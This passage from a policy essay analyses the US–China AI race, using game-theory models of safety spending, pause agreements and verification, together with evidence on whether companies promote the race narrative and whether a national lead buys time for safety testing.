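If two equally capable states both choose a safety level of 0.8 and their enmity is 1, each has a 50% chance of winning and then an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, for an expected payoff of 0.40. If one of them cuts its safety level to 0.6, its score is 0.2 higher than its rival's. With a decisiveness of 1, its chance of winning rises only to 55% and its payoff falls to 0.33, so the cut is a mistake. With a decisiveness of 10, its chance of winning rises to 88% and its payoff to 0.53. If enmity were 0.4, however, the same cut would lower the state's payoff from 0.64 to 0.59 even at a decisiveness of 10.

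Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that the side with the higher score is more likely to win. States that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless decisiveness is high. *Racing to the Precipice* found that knowing a rival's capability raised the risk. In its model the higher score always wins, so decisiveness is at its maximum.

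They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, because developers then know how to turn resources into results. Frontier models fit that description fairly well. Publishing estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models probably calms the rivalry while the gap is six to nine months, but could intensify it if the gap shrank to a few weeks.

A wide gap between rivals isn't always safe either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind does not use the risky technology until it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same model shows that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. This is likely because a state that dreads its rival's victory and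 cannot win a careful race has little to lose by taking the risk. Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that, in this model, spending more on safety can also increase risk by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner. Gan found much the same among companies.

### Why a worse catastrophe might not slow anyone down

It seems natural to expect that two states would stop racing if the shared danger were large enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they might not. In Tan's model, two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π its system is safe and worth V. Otherwise the system causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. If the second state gets none of the value, the expected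 payoffs are:

- πV − (1 − π)D − I for deploying first
- −(1 − π)D for letting the rival deploy first

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state prefers to deploy first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

If π is 50%, V and D are both 100, and I is 10, deploying first has an expected payoff of −10, and letting the rival go first has one of −50. The state therefore deploys a system that it expects to do it more harm than good. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". With π, D and I fixed at these values, the region runs from a V of 20, above which going first is better than going second, to a V of 120, above which deploying first has a positive expected payoff. If D were 1,000, the region would run from 20 to 1,020.

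Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that doesn't strike first survives. Only striking leads to the destruction of nuclear war, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

Tan also considers states that trust their own safety work more than their rival's. If each believes its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, each expects going first to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 10 points. With D at 100, that reduction is worth 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so each state would go first for any positive V. This reason to hurry is stronger for governments that worry more about catastrophe.

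The danger cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys an equally unsafe system at once. Suppose instead that the rival might also wait, and that nothing bad happens if both do. With the original numbers, waiting is better if the chance that the rival deploys is below 20%. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, that threshold rises to 92%. So a greater danger does restrain states if each thinks the other might also wait.

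Chinese models are months behind for now, so China could not immediately deploy a system that an American company had withheld. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could let the leading state weigh risks normally while its rival is far from being able to deploy. Near the end of the race, monitoring could do harm, because a state that sees its rival about to finish may rush to deploy an unsafe system first.

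The assumption that the second state gets nothing is also doubtful. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, mainly because AI has uses across the economy. A country that came second could still use the technology. That alone would not remove the problem, because if the second state kept 20% of the value in the original example, the suicide region would still run from 33 to 150.

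Tan proposes two remedies. One would guarantee the second state a share of the prize. In the example, a share of about 45% would make both states wait until deployment was worth its risk to the two of them together. The other would require a large deposit, which a developer would forfeit by deploying without independent safety certification. A national regulator could demand such a deposit from a company, but nobody has the authority to demand one from Washington or Beijing. This remedy therefore suits companies much better than the states in Tan's model.

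### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues against racing, starting from the assumptions that might lead the United States to race. These are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their survival first.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence look necessary also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive, then a state that sees its rival about to build it has a reason to attack before the rival finishes. A race also gives both sides a reason to loosen the restraints that keep AI under control. Even if the United States won safely, whoever controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over other Americans too, which threatens liberal democracy.

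The risk of war is the most doubtful part of this case. Rendall and colleagues point out that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that seems harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. But officials who do not believe in superintelligence have less reason to race for it, so the argument still applies to those who do.

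Katzke and Futerman also argue that the two countries face a *trust dilemma* rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 7, a mutual race at 3 and holding back alone at 0. Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint because it still risks war and loss of control. This government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If it valued racing alone at 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and it would race even if it were sure its rival would hold back.

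Inspections can be enough in a trust dilemma, because each government only needs to know that the other has stopped, but in a prisoner's dilemma they have to come with a penalty for cheating. The game the two countries are in depends on how much their leaders would value winning alone, and American officials often talk as if they would value it a great deal. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration that whoever wins AI wins. A president who believes that, and who thinks the risk of losing control of AI is small, is in a prisoner's dilemma.

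### What a foreign rival does to a common rule

State rivalry can also weaken the remedy for commercial competition. Gan's model of a common rule for companies left out foreign competitors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that is six months behind and keeps racing.

If the first country's companies followed the common rule and spent only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, the second country would overtake the first after about 14 months. If the first country keeps its usual level of safety research and wants to stay ahead, its best share for capability research is 2.5%. The probability of a catastrophe caused by either country is then 57%, compared with 80% if both race at full speed. Raising safety research to 25% of computing power, with 5% for capability research, lowers the probability to 41%. A common rule among American companies would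 still help, but far less than it would without China.

Some rules could even increase the risk. A rule that slows development whenever the monthly danger reaches a ceiling cuts the risk from the leader's AI from 75% to 65% if the follower is ignored, but it raises the total risk from 80% to 97% once the follower is included. The ceiling slows the leader mainly in the last stretch, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then catches up, so two countries would have highly dangerous AI at the same time.

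These figures are based on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes the takeoff period. If the second country also continued to the end of the period and its AI remained dangerous, the 57% would rise to 83%.

### How long a pause could last

Gan then works out how long the two countries could hold to an agreement to pause, starting with how long the leader could safely stop on its own. If the gap is 100 points, the follower initially gains 3.3 points a month from its own research and another 13.3 by learning from the leader. The gain from learning is a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it falls to 6.7 points a month once the gap has halved. Closing the whole gap therefore takes about 12 months, compared with six if the follower kept its initial pace.

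Gan estimates that a leader with a six-month lead could halt for about a year before the follower drew level. The estimate depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from learning. Gan calculates that this share is initially 81%, based on the AI Futures Project's judgment that catching up would take about a year. Nobody has measured the share directly.

If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and continues its safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If both countries pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%. An agreement is valuable mainly for longer pauses, which the leader can't make on its own. A mutual pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months reduces it to 2.3%, again assuming that the danger ends once one country finishes.

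Each country would still be tempted to cheat. In Gan's example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each government, and a mutual race is worth 1.0. A secret advance that the other side does not answer in time gives the cheater 3.2 and the other side 0.6. If the other side detects the advance in time, it resumes racing, and both get 1.0. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating no better than complying, because 32% of 1.0 plus 68% of 3.2 is about 2.5.

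*Verification*, the checking that each side is keeping the agreement, has to provide that 32% chance before the cheater catches up. The time available shrinks during the pause because both countries keep building data centers. At the growth rate Gan assumes, the speed of research doubles every year, so a secret program that starts later in the pause closes the same gap in ability sooner.

| Months into the pause | Time for a secret program to catch up (months) | Detection rate needed (per month) | Value of the pause after paying for verification |
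|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7% | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.5% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% | 0.70 |

Verification costs more as the required detection rate rises. A government stays in the agreement only as long as the pause is worth at least as much to it as a race, which has a value of 1.0. In the example, the pause's value falls to 1.0 at month 18.9, when a secret program would need 6.9 months to catch up.

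If verification cost half as much, each government could pay for twice the detection rate, and the agreement would survive until the time a secret program needed to catch up fell to about 3.4 months. The catch-up time never falls that far during the 36-month pause in the example. By month 31.8, a secret program would need 4.2 months to catch up, which is all that remains of the pause. From then on, a cheater could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so the model no longer applies. If verification cost twice as much, neither government would sign.

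With four-month testing rounds, 18.9 months allows four safety iterations, and 31.8 months allows seven. Both periods are far longer than companies racing one another would get, but much shorter than some plans require. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, for example, calls for a five-year pause.

The agreement would end sooner if the leader were slow to restart after detecting cheating. Cooperation would last until month 14.8 if restarting took one month, and until month 10.9 if it took two. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so no agreement would be possible at the normal cost of verification. This is an argument for negotiating while the follower still has much less computing power.

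The dates are much less certain than the mechanism. Gan invented the governments' payoffs for illustration and assumed a milder danger than the takeoff scenario does. With the scenario's level of danger, a leader that discovered cheating would at first rather keep waiting than rejoin the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and cooperation lasts only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the agreement would collapse almost immediately because there would be too little to gain from it.

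A 32% chance of detection would deter a government that calculates the way Gan's governments do, but it also leaves a 68% chance that a secret program would succeed, and many officials would want much more assurance. Catching 90% of secret programs at the start of the pause would take a detection rate of about 19% a month, more than three times what either government in the example would pay for.

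On the other hand, Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma, and cheating is tempting only if it is fairly safe. In Gan's example, a secret advance carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, compared with 10% for a mutual pause. If governments believed a secret advance carried a risk above 34%, they would prefer the pause. They would then be in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, and verification would only have to reassure each government that the others were pausing.

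### Companies and states compared

The models of companies and states differ in ways that affect how much correction time a race leaves.

| Assumption | Companies | States | Effect on correction time between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Two for Fudenberg and Koh, usually three in Gan's company model | Two | Longer, because each has one rival to watch and bears a larger share of the danger |
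| Prize | Profits, with an extra share for the market leader | Control or military dominance; Tan gives the second state almost nothing | Shorter, because coming second looks worse |
| Enforcer | A government can impose a common rule | None; a state can only threaten to resume racing | Shorter |
| Shared harm | A disaster ends every company's profits | A disaster hits both countries, but cancels out for Tan | Longer if waiting reduces the danger, no different if the rival would deploy anyway |
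| Information | Companies see rivals' released models, and may hide internal ones for a while | Ranges from unknown to public for Emery-Xu and colleagues; costly to obtain for Gan | Usually shorter, because secret programs make restraint harder |
| Binding contracts | Courts can enforce pledges such as a windfall clause | A pact lasts only while both states gain from it | Shorter, and shrinking as computing power grows |

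Rivalry between states is harder to stop mainly because no authority above them can enforce a common rule. Companies have to follow such a rule however much they would gain from leading. Between states, the size of that gain always matters, because any agreement has to be worth more to each government than the chance of winning.

### Why two states might cooperate more easily

Cooperation is easier when there are few players and they have a lot at stake together, as Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued in 1985. Gan points out that a pause between two leading AI powers would meet both conditions. The US government has to watch one rival government, whereas each frontier company has to watch several competitors. The lack of a world government does not rule out agreements either, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their strategic weapons.

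A government that cares about its citizens' lives may also take more of the damage into account than a company that considers only its own profits, which gives it a reason to stop at a lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh think their results for companies might also apply to competition between the United States and China, in which case the two governments could restrain each other without any authority above them. They would still leave out much of the harm, because Americans and Chinese make up only about a fifth of the world's population.

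Two other analyses suggest that states could restrain themselves. Tan describes a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the model describes the choice before a race begins, not a race already under way. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

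Rivals who both want to stop may keep racing if neither can see what the other is doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they monitor each other poorly, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will give up first. States are likely to have the same problem, and they are better than companies at keeping secrets.

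States could make some progress without ending their rivalry. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns about making AI safe. In Gan's example, a pause agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9 if it also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, because a safer pause is more valuable and there is less reason to cheat.

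All of these models begin with two states that are already racing or about to start. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if Americans keep insisting that the race has begun.

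## The case that the US–China race is largely a story told by companies

China may not be racing the United States to superintelligence. Some researchers think American companies and their allies promote the idea of a race between states because it wins them military contracts, public money and lighter rules. If so, state rivalry comes partly from commercial competition, and Washington could relieve much of both pressures by regulating its own companies, without Beijing's agreement.

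The best-known proponent of this view is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and then lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the further point that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. On this account, the actual race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

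### How the story spread

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, sets out the history. One of the four told much of it to a wider audience in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The evidence consists of speeches, advertisements, congressional testimony, lobbying campaigns and funding links, alongside the policies that followed. It can show who promoted the idea of a race and what they stood to gain, but not what officials would have believed without that promotion.

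In 2017 China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points to the notes he brought to that hearing, which a news photographer captured. They show that he planned to answer any proposal to break up Facebook by saying that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies.

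Others soon used the same argument. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook warned that antitrust bills threatened national security. Twelve former security officials followed with a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations supported by big technology companies. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more to counter China, and won contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million, respectively.

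In 2024 California legislators proposed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". That was unlikely, because Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If testing had delayed each American release by a month without delaying work on the next model, the lead would have shrunk to six months and stayed there. If testing had also delayed the start of the next model, the lead would have shrunk by a month per generation and disappeared after seven generations.

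But people outside the companies also shaped the story. The most important American measure against Chinese AI, the chip export controls of October 2022, owed a lot to officials who had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research center. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, traces the idea behind the controls to people who worked on AI safety. They first proposed limiting access to computing power to stop anyone from misusing AI, and policymakers then applied the idea specifically to China. The controls cost Nvidia and other American chip companies sales. The research center was funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. That foundation, now under a new name, is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer had little to gain by including it in the story.

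### What companies said before and after

Some people who now run AI companies used to talk about China very differently. In 2017 Dario Amodei warned that a US–China race "can create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". In 2023 he told Congress that pausing American development would hand AI's power to adversaries with different values. By May 2026 his company, Anthropic, considered it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party (*2028*, 2026).

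*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how Altman's public message also changed, from presenting AI as a project for everyone's benefit in 2023 to warning a year later that China would use a lead in AI to build new cyberweapons. Google promised in 2018 not to use AI for weapons, but in February 2025 it dropped the promise and wrote that democracies should lead in a global competition.

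These changes look suspicious because a company that serves national security has a better claim on public money than one that serves everybody, but they don't prove insincerity. Amodei could have disliked the race in 2017, later decided that it was unavoidable, and concluded that the more careful side should win. Models also became far more powerful over those years. Altman's case is harder to defend because he was warning intelligence officials about China in 2017, years before he made the argument prominent in public.

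### What companies asked the government for

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Abiri read the submissions of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon, along with speeches and testimony, for *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). OpenAI said the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment, and warned that American developers might move abroad if they could not get enough energy.

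Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's document, with at least one in every policy proposal. The proposals covered data centers, government purchases of AI and copyright. OpenAI wanted the right to train on copyrighted work without permission and called this "a matter of national security", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy* (2025). Even if the rivalry is real, it is hard to see why a copyright exemption would count as a security measure, except that OpenAI needed one.

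The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that the government received 8,755 comments, so the four that Abiri discusses can't show what a typical comment emphasized. They show what some of the most powerful companies chose to emphasize. But those companies wanted more than lighter rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted closer cooperation with government on security, including a stronger federal capacity to assess powerful models, so fear of China can be used to argue for more testing as well as less.

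Companies may also have found a receptive audience in the Senate. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, a 2026 thematic study of testimony at the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked unrestricted AI development to American values and that a number of senators then did the same. That order suggests the witnesses may have influenced the senators, but senators had their own reasons to talk about China, and many had done so for years.

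Lobbyists do not always persuade policymakers that America should tolerate monopolies at home to beat monopolies abroad. In 2021 the Biden administration rejected that idea and ordered agencies to promote competition. The AI Now Institute notes that China was itself taking tougher antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent, which weakens the lobbyists' case.

### Invented, exaggerated or merely profitable

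People who call the race a story can mean that companies invented it, that they exaggerate it, or that they profit from it whether or not it is real. The evidence differs greatly from one claim to the next.

The claim that the race was invented is too strong if it covers the whole rivalry. China's 2017 plan and the export controls were real, and *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) accepted that talk of a race reflected real shifts in strategy by companies and states. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the narrower story of a Chinese state racing to superintelligence, and here his case is stronger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI as a tool and are not aiming for AGI, and other experts have given similar accounts. Still, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said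 they want to build AGI, so some Chinese companies are in this race even if their government isn't.

The claim that the race is exaggerated has good support in the figures on money and chips. Brookings puts Alibaba's planned AI investment at over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in a single year, an average of more than $160 billion each. According to estimates cited by the Hudson Institute, Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Hudson cites these estimates while arguing that America should keep its lead, so it did not choose them to make China look harmless.

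The American government has not always behaved as if it were in a race for survival either. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also see much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race.

Chinese models are six to nine months behind American ones, a much smaller gap than the one in chips, partly because Chinese developers learn from their American counterparts. China is therefore close behind, as some officials worry, but lobbyists exaggerate when they warn that a single safety law would put it in front.

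The best supported of the three claims is that companies profit from the story, and it doesn't depend on what China is doing. Companies have cited China in arguing for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China falls further behind, and Nvidia wants looser ones so that the world comes to depend on American technology. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Transformer about an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

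A warning about the US–China race can be true even if companies profit from it. Abiri leaves open whether the arms race is real, but argues that dropping safety rules would not make a country more secure even if it were, because dangerous abilities spread to rivals within months. Someone who thinks the rivalry is entirely real can therefore still reject the lobbying that appeals to it.

### Officials and researchers who believe it

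Many people who fear losing to China do not own an AI company. Biden administration officials told Axios reporters in private that they calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the contest the defining technological rivalry of a generation. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the two countries are investing so heavily because AI could greatly increase a state's power. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers.

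It is often impossible to separate sincere belief from financial interest. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. His writing could be read as a sales pitch, or his fund as a bet on what he sincerely believes.

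Events in September 2026 are the hardest to explain with the simple version of this theory. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for slower progress, and the US government refused, citing China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge. If the story existed only to serve the companies, officials would not be using it to reject what several company leaders were asking for. Companies may have helped spread the belief and then lost control of it. Company leaders are also divided. In August, Zuckerberg was still recommending actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

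### How a false belief can start a race

A government that believes it is in a race can cause one. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a government holds back only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. Suppose Beijing needs that likelihood to be above 50%. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that Washington will hold back, it holds back too. If a year of American speeches about winning lowers that estimate to 40%, it races, even though its goals haven't changed. The American claim that China is racing would then be true, even if a lobbyist invented it.

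Werner thinks something like this has already begun with chips. The United States restricted exports, and China responded by limiting sales of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. In May 2024 China also announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. Each step gives the other side a reason to respond. But the fund was China's third in a decade, so the country had been trying to make its own chips long before the 2022 controls. Triolo reports that even Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and a prominent advocate of competing with China, now basically admits that the controls sped up Chinese progress, though nobody knows by how much.

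The belief can also weaken people in China who want more caution. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, which describes a race for global dominance, made life very hard for those in China arguing for safety measures.

Werner accepts that companies would be right to raise the alarm if Beijing were fully committed to the race and Washington were falling behind. In 2024 she judged that China was about a year behind the US. The gap has narrowed since then, but there is still little sign that Beijing is fully committed.

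### The Chinese version of the charge

Chinese commentators also think that Americans tell a self-serving story about AI, and that calls for a slowdown are part of it. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who see no real disagreement between Amodei and Johnson, since both want to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, said that American companies had become nervous about Chinese models and "want others to slow down while they keep running".

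This reading is partly fair. Amodei's letter combined a slower pace with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, so his plan would help preserve America's lead. Ma's prediction that no company would slow down has held up less well. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than two weeks later, though only for a matter of weeks. Global Times also has an interest, because China's government opposes the chip controls and gains if readers see the safety argument as a cover for them.

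The charge matters if officials in Beijing believe it, whether or not it is fair. A government that takes American calls for restraint as a trick will not expect America to hold back, and in a trust dilemma that is enough to make it race. The chip controls in Amodei's plan are meant to give American companies room to slow down, but they also make his offer harder for Beijing to believe.

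## The case that a national lead buys time for safety

Amodei's plan depends on the idea that a country can be careful only if its nearest rival is well behind. People who hold this view want the United States to stay ahead of China so that American developers have months to test their systems and correct problems when AI becomes most dangerous.

### Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Bessent

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a national lead would give the United States time to work on safety. He made the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. If the United States entered it only two months ahead of China, he argued, it would be too afraid of losing to pause. With a two-year lead, it could cash in part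 of the lead, as he put it, by stopping for six months partway through or by moving a large share of its computing power from making AI stronger to making it safe.

Aschenbrenner dismissed the hope of a safety treaty as fanciful. The arms agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so a country that cheated by building more would have gained little. Cheating on an AI treaty could bring lasting dominance if a few months' lead were enough to secure it. He would therefore offer China a deal only once an American victory was clear. Under that deal, China would accept safety rules and limits on new weapons, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

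Amodei was more cautious in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He thought democracies could not stop AI or slow it much, because authoritarian countries would carry on. But he argued that denying China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. Laws and industry standards would manage the race between their own companies.

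In June he asked for more in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed that independent testers check every model above a certain size for its ability to help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, and for the risk of losing control of it. The government could block the release of a model that failed. He also proposed that a coalition of democracies share chips with one another and withhold them from their adversaries. By September he was calling outright for a slower pace.

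Officials agree with Amodei that the US should stay ahead of China. In June, Treasury Secretary Bessent said China getting ahead was the country's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if Beijing won (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). But the administration has flatly rejected the industry's calls to slow down, according to Curi and Caputo (2026, *Scoop*).

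In October, Bessent told Brown (2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*) that the government wanted "safe acceleration". Its reviews of new models were voluntary, though it reserved the right to intervene if a company pressed ahead despite safety concerns. Bessent said executives who feared losing control of their models should slow down. In November he described a dialogue with China on testing methods and serious incidents, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither side committed to slowing development.

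Amodei wants to give up part of the lead for safety, under rules that bind every company. Bessent wants to keep the lead and leaves the decision to slow down mostly to each company, though companies are poorly placed to make it.

### Why one company cannot spend the country's lead

Suppose the leading American company, A, has just reached the level at which AI becomes dangerous. Another American company, B, is one month behind, and the leading Chinese developer is eight months behind. If all three progress at the same speed, the United States could stop advancing for eight months before China caught up, which is enough time for two four-month rounds of testing.

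If A pauses alone, B catches up after one month. A can then restart, having completed a quarter of one round, or keep waiting and fall behind. If it waits the full eight months, it finishes both rounds on its own model, but by then B is seven months past the dangerous level and has done no extra testing. A's pause has delayed the first American company's passing that level by only one month. The country is still seven months ahead of China, but no company can use those months for safety.

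A rule that made A and B wait together would make all eight months available. The government could use them for a complete halt, or have both companies work at half speed for 16 months. Using them all would be unwise, because the United States would then be level with China at the most dangerous point. Stopping after one round would leave a lead of four months.

The real figures are similar to those in the example. China is six to nine months behind, and the top American companies are about six weeks apart, so a company acting alone can use between a sixth and a quarter of the national lead. That lead may allow a longer pause than its length suggests, since Gan estimates that a six-month lead would cover a halt of about a year. But rivalry between American companies would still stop any one of them from using the full lead.

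### Going faster does not add time

A country can lengthen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival, but only slowing the rival adds time for correction. Suppose American companies will reach the dangerous level in January 2028 and Chinese companies in September. The Americans can wait until September. If they speed up and arrive in December 2027, their lead grows from eight months to nine, but the deadline is still September, so they have only moved a month from before the dangerous level to after it.

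That month might be worth moving, since researchers can learn more from testing a dangerous model than a weak one. But if Chinese developers learn from the faster American work, they will arrive before September and the Americans will have lost time. If a shortage of chips delays the Chinese until December 2028, the Americans can wait 11 months without giving anything up. This is the best argument for Amodei's version of the policy over Bessent's, because Amodei's relies on holding China back, while acceleration mostly brings the danger closer.

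### Chips, theft and copying

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, to estimate the effect of American chip controls. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much. If the US government also allowed sales of advanced chips, the ratio could fall to 1.7. The government has since allowed some sales.

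Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without smuggling them. Anthropic points out that American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, and cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. It thinks closing such loopholes and stopping distillation could produce an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That is much larger than the current lead, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

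Distillation works only on a model whose outputs the copier can see. A company that holds back a new model for testing also protects it from distillation, so the months of delay set the company back a little less than they seem to.

Waiting gives no such protection against theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned. Spies who stole them would end an eight-month lead in a day. Aschenbrenner worried that China could steal a model able to do AI research and then, by taking fewer precautions, reach superintelligence first. A long halt would make theft easier by giving spies months to break into the company's computers and take its most dangerous model. A country that plans to use its lead for testing therefore has to secure its laboratories first.

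Research methods are harder to protect than model weights. Aschenbrenner expected American methods to be as useful as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but thought someone could explain the main ones in an hour-long phone call. Alexander found that most advances in one country soon spread to the other. Secrecy would slow this down, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check the work for faults.

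### What safety rules cost in lead

Opponents of safety rules say they would hand the lead to China. Alexander tried to estimate the cost of complying with laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mostly require the biggest companies to publish a safety policy, test for catastrophic abilities and report dangerous results. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work, which is at most 0.1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train a future flagship model.

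People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1%. He added another 1% for rules that safety advocates were likely to ask for next, including outside audits and chip location checks. Together, these would reduce an American model that could have been 10 times as large as China's best to about 9.8 times as large.

Alexander judged a tenfold advantage in computing power to be worth one to two years. If each further tenfold advantage is worth the same, his other figures also convert into months. He considered that he might have underestimated how much a safety rule adds to training costs by a factor of ten, and that ten such rules might accumulate. Ten rules that each added 10% would multiply training costs by 2.6.

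| Case | American advantage in computing power | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|
| Controls with no smuggling | 31 times | 18–36 months |
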